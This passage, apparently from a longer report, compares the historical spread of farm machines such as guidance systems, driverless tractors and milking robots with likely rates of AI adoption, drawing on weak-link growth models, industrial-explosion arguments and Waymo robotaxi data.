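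The accuracy of the drone forecast depends on whether work done by contractors counts. If the 27 percent in 2025 were dealers with their own crews, the forecast was far too high. But with contractors included, about half of dealers offered drone application in 2024, and CropLife reports the same for 2026, which is more than the dealers had planned.

Experience doesn't seem to have made dealers less optimistic. In nearly every survey since 2017, they have expected variable-rate pesticide services to grow by 13 to 30 percentage points over the next three years. In 2019, 20 percent offered the service and another 30 percent planned to by 2022, which would have brought the total to half. *2022 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2022) found that about a third offered it. In 2025, another 17 percent said they would add it by 2028.

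Dealers' current expectations for driverless machines will provide a similar test. In Precision Farming Dealer's 2025 survey, nearly half of equipment dealers said they were very likely to invest in autonomy within two years, up from 30 percent a year earlier. One dealer thought machines with no operator were 10 to 20 years from being mainstream. Given the suppliers' record, that estimate deserves more weight than the rise in enthusiasm.

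### Deere's plan for 2030

In May 2022, Deere told investors it planned to have a fully autonomous corn and soybean system by 2030. Precision Farming Dealer quotes Igino Cafiero, who ran a driverless-tractor company that Deere had bought, listing the jobs it would cover: spring tillage, planting, spraying, harvest and fall tillage.

By December 2026 Deere had equipment for two of the five jobs. It released the tractor kit for tillage in February 2025 (John Deere, 2025), and added versions of a ripper for autumn and of two wide field cultivators for spring (John Deere, 2026). Deere has used half of its time and has four years left for planting, spraying and harvest, which are harder because mistakes in them cost more. It could still meet its date.

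Some other statements from that event can already be checked. Cafiero expected autonomy to spread quickly through the machines farmers already owned, but fewer than 100 farms were using it three and a half years later. Deere also planned to build the sensors into every 8R tractor within a few years, so farmers could turn on driverless operation by tapping a screen. By 2025, some new models were leaving the factory ready for autonomy. If Deere gets the hardware onto most new tractors, buying autonomy will become much easier, as happened with autosteer.

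Deere's 2030 target is for what it will sell, not what farmers will use. If a complete system went on sale that year and spread as quickly as guidance did, it would reach 10 percent adoption around 2039.

Nearly all of these forecasts come from people who sell the machines and so have reason to sound hopeful in public. Their record is weak evidence of how well an economist with no stake would have done.

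### Machines that never got a curve

Every machine with a 10-to-90 time in the table succeeded, or at least lasted long enough to be surveyed. Kinze's driverless grain cart never reached general sale, and Abundant Robotics closed two years after its apple picker worked in a commercial orchard, so neither machine has a growth rate. Using the table's times to predict how fast a new machine will spread therefore assumes that it will survive too.

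Suppose ten machines are each on 0.1 percent of farms. Six fail, and the other four reach 10 percent after 9, 17, 20 and 25 years. A historian who finds only the four survivors would conclude that a new machine has a 75 percent chance of reaching 10 percent within 20 years. The true figure is 30 percent, because only three of the ten machines did so. Nobody knows the real failure rate for farm machines, because nobody has kept a list of all the ones that companies tried to sell.

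In the 1960s and 1970s, mechanical harvesters took over almost the whole crop of canning tomatoes in a few years. Yet the Center for Immigration Studies reports that the average labour needed to harvest an acre of fruit, vegetables and other horticultural crops had fallen by only 20 percent by 1976, and that later predictions of steady further progress did not come true. UC Davis notes that workers in some places still pick fresh tomatoes by hand.

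A related error comes from choosing the ceiling on adoption in hindsight. An analyst can pick the ceiling that makes the curve fit well, which makes past adoption look more predictable than it was at the time. The guidance data up to 2016 were compatible with a ceiling of either 70 or 100 percent, and only the flat estimates after 2021 made 70 percent look likely. For driverless tractors, the ceiling could be most large farms, or only the few with big, flat fields close together.

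These speeds also leave out the years of development before the first sale. Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) dates the start of work on the tomato harvester to 1949. Machines were picking half the crop about 16 years later, but less than five years after the first sale. A Dutch school milked a cow automatically in 1983, nine years before the first milking robot went on sale, and Deere worked with test customers for five years before releasing its tillage kit. A forecaster who uses the tomato harvester's speed to predict the spread of apple-picking robots should first add the years engineers will need to build one that works.

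## What farm machinery can and cannot predict about AI

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often point to machines that took decades to spread. Applied to farm machinery, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines that do physical work have usually taken decades to spread.
2. Much of AI's economic effect must come through physical work, or through workplaces that people have to reorganize first.
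3. AI will not remove the causes of the delay.
4. So AI's effect on the economy will be gradual.

The best-known defenders of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They expect AI's transformative effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", in a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Narayanan told O'Reilly that adoption differs from technical progress because it depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organizations find new business models. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that the effects will be gradual even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly. So their view might be refuted by evidence about how machines spread, but not by a new breakthrough in AI.

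### Were farmers slow, or were the machines not good enough?

The history of other machines fits the claim that physical automation takes decades. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become widely used in factories, and about a hundred in ships and railways. Electric motors date from the 1800s but transformed factories only about fifty years later, because owners had to rearrange their buildings around many small motors instead of one big engine.

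Histories of slow adoption don't show whether buyers were slow to adopt a good machine or the machine wasn't good enough yet. Tractors spread slowly in large part because they weren't good enough yet, and probably also because farm wages were low. If poor machines and cheap labour caused the delay, a machine that improves very quickly could also spread very quickly.

Rinehart (2026), in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, draws the opposite lesson from the same tractors. He thinks AI is in its "Wheat Belt stage", useful for a narrow range of work, as tractors were before the Farmall. He expects the transformation to depend less on what AI models can do than on whether firms reorganise their work around them. His evidence about firms is reasonable. AI raised the productivity of call-centre workers by 14 percent on average, but most companies are still running pilots and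 only a minority have seen a measurable effect on profits.

The Farmall is weak support for his conclusion, though, because corn farmers were mainly waiting for a tractor that could do most of their work. Their wait is a reason to pay close attention to what the machine can do.

In David's model of the reaper, adoption speeds up when the threshold farm size falls faster. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that since 1950 farm machines have improved at least 3.2 percentage points a year faster than people doing farm tasks. In the computer industry, the gap has been at least 9.5 points a year since 1987. If the threshold fell at exactly those rates, and farm sizes varied as much as in the earlier example, adoption would take about 80 years to go from 10 to 90 percent at the farm rate and 27 years at the computer rate. If the threshold halved every year,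 the same rise would take less than four years.

But AI is only part of what a farmer pays for. In the tillage example, the kit costs $18,500 a year, of which $10,000 is a subscription. Competition between software companies could push the subscription price towards zero, but the other $8,500 pays for cameras, wiring, interest and repairs. Without any subscription, the break-even size would fall from 5,300 acres to about 2,400 and stay there until the hardware got cheaper.

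Newer technologies seem to reach countries sooner. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separate the adoption lag (how long a technology takes to arrive in a country) from how intensively the country then uses it. They find that over two centuries the lags of poor countries have converged with those of rich ones, while the intensity of use has diverged. An earlier summary of their work, quoted on the blog himaginary (2013), covers 25 technologies in 132 countries and reports that countries now start using new technologies earlier than they used to.

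A shorter lag is weaker evidence for rapid automation than it sounds. In Griliches's terms, it means that adoption starts earlier, but not necessarily that adoption grows faster or reaches a higher ceiling. Milking robots, for example, reached the United States over twenty years ago and are still rare there.

### How far AI can go without physical work

Much work needs no machine other than a computer. Jones and Tonetti note that workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and assume for illustration that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. On that assumption, AI could reach about a third of the economy through software alone.

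The gain might still be modest because of what economists call weak links. Most production needs many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the scarcest one limits the total. A farm that could plant instantly would still harvest no more than its combine could handle. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens to GDP if AI does some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changes:

new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

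Here s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for now, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With s at one-third and σ at 0.3, their preferred value, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by just under a fifth. The gain is very sensitive to σ, which is hard to measure. If σ is 0.5, GDP rises by 50 percent, and if it is 0.75, GDP more than triples.

By the same formula, if AI and robots did all the physical work too, s would be two-thirds and the gain would be about 60 percent. Automating the physical half of labour would add twice as much as automating the cognitive half, because physical work would limit output once cognitive work was automated.

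However, the calculation doesn't count any office workers moving into physical jobs when AI replaces them. If all of them moved, and did the work as well as the people already there, the amount of physical labour would double, and the gain from automating cognitive work would rise from just under a fifth to nearly half. Farm mechanization also released workers for other jobs, but this took decades.

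Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, relies on this kind of adjustment in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. With s at 95 percent and σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain. Much of this disagreement is about whether people can change jobs, which has little to do with AI.

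In their full model, Jones and Tonetti do let workers move, and they let automation speed up research. If automation continues much as it has since 1950, economic growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

These forecasts depend heavily on a shaky measurement, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines did. By this measure, farming has automated about 2 percent of its remaining human tasks each year since 1950, which halves them every 35 years. For software, the rate has been 3.2 percent since 1987, which halves the remaining tasks every 22 years. If the true rates were half as high, the smallest advantage of machines over people that fits the data for private business would fall from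 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that large gains will not come until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Conversable Economist (2026), summarizing the published version of the paper, expects the effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of this difference to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

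Bayesian Investor objects that Jones extrapolates from past automation, which left a long tail of tasks that were slow to automate, whereas AI may be more general. Farming has such a tail, since the harvester for canning tomatoes was no use for lettuce or apples. A robot that could learn any picking job from a few demonstrations would not have to repeat that history, but the farm record includes only machines built for one job or a few.

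Office work has weak links too. In a study that Ars Technica reported and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to, programmers with AI agents wrote more code but did not finish more software, because people still had to review the code. If AI can take over the reviewing, that bottleneck could disappear much faster than a barn or a tractor wears out.

### Forecasts of AI were too low, and forecasts of farm robots too high

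Manufacturers and dealers mostly expected farm machines to spread faster than they did, whereas recent forecasts about AI have been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI reached 94 percent by September. Expert forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

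Todd's results are a good reason to doubt predictions that AI's abilities will stall. They are much weaker evidence about physical automation, because test scores measure what AI can do and revenue measures what customers pay for it, but neither measures how many acres machines till or how many cows they milk. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The cautious forecasts have therefore been right so far about economic effects, the question closest to the farm record.

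Counting chatbot users has the same weakness as counting farms. In his lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but that its use accounts for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that an hour of use saves about fifteen minutes. But use at work has grown faster than most forecasters expected. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with the 4 percent they had forecast.

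A chatbot is more like hybrid corn than a tractor. It costs little, and a worker can try it on one small job, just as an Iowa farmer could plant a few rows of the new seed. IMD, a Swiss business school, points out that a company can distribute software to billions of people at minimal cost, while someone has to build, deliver and maintain every robot. IMD compares a $20,000 robot to a car, and cars took decades to become common.

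### Which causes of delay could better AI remove?

Better AI would help most directly with perception. A driverless tractor that reliably distinguished blowing leaves from a child would stop less often and could eventually work in orchards among pruning crews.

It would also reduce supervision, but that alone saves little on a large farm. In the tillage example, supervising the machine takes a person 10 percent of the time that driving it would. Cutting that to zero lowers the break-even size only from 5,300 acres to about 4,700. If the same kit could also plant and spray, and so replaced a driver for twice as many hours at the same price, the break-even size would halve. Doing more jobs is worth much more than doing one job perfectly, as the Farmall's success also suggests.

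AI might also improve farmers' decisions. Variable-rate application spread slowly partly because fertilizer recommendations were too poor to justify the effort. AI that learned from thousands of fields might give better recommendations, which farmers could use without a new machine.

No improvement in AI makes an old tractor wear out sooner. Suppose owners replace a tenth of all tractors each year and, from tomorrow, every buyer chooses a driverless one:

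share after t years = 1 − 0.9^t

Half of all tractors are then driverless after about seven years, and 90 percent after about 22. Adoption would take this long even if the product were perfect and no customer doubted it.

Owners sometimes scrap a working machine when the full cost of a new one is less than the cost of running the old one, wages included. On American farms with 150 to 499 cows, labour costs are about $1.75 lower per hundredweight of milk where robots do the milking, but the robots cost at least $2.70 per hundredweight. Leaving aside the upkeep of the milking parlour, robots would have to become about a third cheaper before those farmers had a reason to replace a working parlour. AI could lower the price that far by making robots cheaper to design and build, so the life of old equipment slows adoption but does not set a fixed limit on it.

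AI also can't directly change the size of farms or bring scattered fields together, but it could make small machines more practical by reducing the supervision they need.

The law is the clearest example of something that technical progress can't change by itself. California requires an operator at the controls, however good the tractor is. Safer machines would strengthen the case for a new rule, but legislators and regulators would still have to adopt one. The unions that object to lost jobs would presumably object more to a tractor that worked better.

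### Robots that help to build robots

Binder's main argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which doesn't exist yet and which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He thinks AGI could also operate robots, since people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled physical work for decades. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

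Much of Binder's case comes from input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from the others. An ordinary economy can't double its factories because it wouldn't have enough workers to staff them. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could reinvest its output in more capacity. Using the 2017 tables for 402 industries, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Growth would be slower at first. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double.

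In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases of such an industrial explosion. First AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. The first phase could begin without new machines. A combine that adjusts its own settings already lets a less experienced driver harvest at full capacity, and an AI that talked a novice through a repair would also make up for inexperience.

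Binder argues that slow diffusion would delay the explosion by a few years, and that this matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to enter the economy more like skilled labourers than like cars or trains.

If a robot could replace a farm worker in every job, the Bracero programme would be a better guide to its adoption than the tractor. Growers could put Mexican workers from the programme to work within days, with no new barns, kits or dealers.

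But the condition "at a competitive cost" rules out most of the problems that delayed farm machines. Binder himself writes that current systems are not close to AGI. Until they are, farmers will choose among products that do part of a worker's job, as they did with the Fordson. A delay of a few years also matters a lot in a ten-year forecast.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a related objection: AI's first effects may well arrive gradually, but this doesn't prove that AI is continuous with past technologies. That is correct, and it applies to the comparison with farm machines in particular, since no tractor ever helped to design the next one. But the objection shows only that a slow start is weak evidence about what comes later, not that AI will spread quickly.

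### Robotaxis and warehouse robots

Robotaxis are the best current test outside farming because they need much of the same technology as driverless tractors and have far more money behind them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began driverless rides for the public in Phoenix in 2020. It was open in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 vehicles in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

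Use has grown more slowly than those plans. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data that Waymo files with the state. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent more than at its April peak. Between the second and third quarters, its cars drove 18 percent more miles while rides fell 3 percent. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of all miles. A count of vehicles, or even of miles, can therefore overstate how much work the machines do, as with Chinese farm drones.

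Waymo's cars carried passengers for about 17 million miles in the quarter. Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles in that time, so Waymo's share was about 0.02 percent. If that share grew 50 percent a year, it would reach 10 percent in about 16 years. If it grew as fast as the planned fleet, it would get there in about five. The timing therefore depends heavily on whether Waymo can find riders for the extra cars. Neither figure is a forecast, because these calculations are unreliable for the same reasons they were for driverless tractors.

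Supervision already looks like a minor cost for robotaxis. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If the cars average 15 miles an hour and each instance takes two minutes, staff spend about 0.25 percent of driving time helping, compared with 10 percent in the tillage example. This leaves out cleaning, charging and roadside help. Other obstacles remained. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and needed state approval to expand to 18 counties.

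Good figures for warehouse robots are scarcer. *Physical AI is changing manufacturing* (Wolf and Willige, 2025) names Amazon and the electronics maker Foxconn as early adopters of AI-driven robots. Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, thirteen years after buying the warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems. That is very fast for a machine that needs a building designed around it. But Amazon was building new warehouses throughout those years, so it could often plan for robots from the start, while most dairy farmers already had a barn. Many of the robots also move shelves or parcels to people, who do the handling.

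### Sorting work by what adoption requires

Forecasters can estimate how quickly an AI product will spread from the adoption rate of a farm technology that required buyers to make similar changes. This works better than treating any single farm machine as a guide to AI in general.

| What adoption requires | Nearest farm record | 10-to-90 time | Similar work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Hybrid corn in Iowa, a loose match | 4 years | Translation, customer service, programming |
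| A kit on an existing machine | Guidance on US corn land | 16–20 years | Driving lorries, forklifts and excavators |
| A cheap new machine | Spraying drones in the United States | 18 years, very rough | Cleaning, inspection, short deliveries |
| A rebuilt site | Milking robots in the Netherlands | 42 years | Older factories, warehouses and kitchens |

The order is more reliable than the times, because each row is based on a single technology. The sorting can also go wrong, as it does for variable-rate application, which needed only a fairly cheap kit but spread much more slowly than guidance. Office software that depends on good data and whose benefit is hard to see could spread just as slowly, even if it takes only a minute to install.

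The tomato harvester is an exception in the other direction. It required large changes but spread in about three years, because everything it needed was ready when growers lost their workers. The times in the table therefore apply only if there is no comparable shock.

Robotaxis don't fit neatly into any row because the car is new and expensive, but passengers pay by the ride, much as a rice farmer pays a drone contractor by the hectare. Only the fleet owner has to raise the capital, so robotaxis could spread faster than privately sold driverless cars.

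Better AI may matter most where it lets a new machine work without rebuilding the site. If a robot could milk cows in an ordinary parlour, the farmer would not have to rebuild the barn, and the Dutch record would no longer be the right guide to how quickly such robots spread. The same applies to any robot that can work in a kitchen or factory designed for people.

### What is peculiar about farms

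Farming makes up about 1 percent of American GDP. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited free farm work would raise GDP by about 1 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than half a percent if it is 0.3. Roughly a quarter of American workers farmed in 1920, so the tractor's slow spread held back a large part of the economy. Driverless tractors can't have an effect on that scale, however fast they spread. Farming is useful here as an example of physical automation, but it isn't a large part of AI's economic effect.

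Farming is also an unusual example, even compared with other physical work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private business as a whole would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth, and farming at least 28 percent. Both figures are minimums, so the true gap could be smaller, but better seed, fertilizer and breeding probably did more for farms than anything similar did for most businesses.

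Many farmers drive their own tractors, so automating the job saves them little cash, whereas a warehouse company pays wages for nearly every hour of work it automates. But a robot can work more easily in an empty field than on a street or in a hospital ward, and its mistakes are less likely to hurt someone.

The biggest difference between farming and other uses of AI is probably that farm work is seasonal. The tillage kit works about 650 hours a year on a 5,000-acre farm, so its $18,500 yearly cost comes to $28 per hour of driving, nearly as much as the driver's $30 hourly wage. A machine with the same yearly cost that ran 6,000 hours a year, in a warehouse or on city streets, would cost about $3 an hour.
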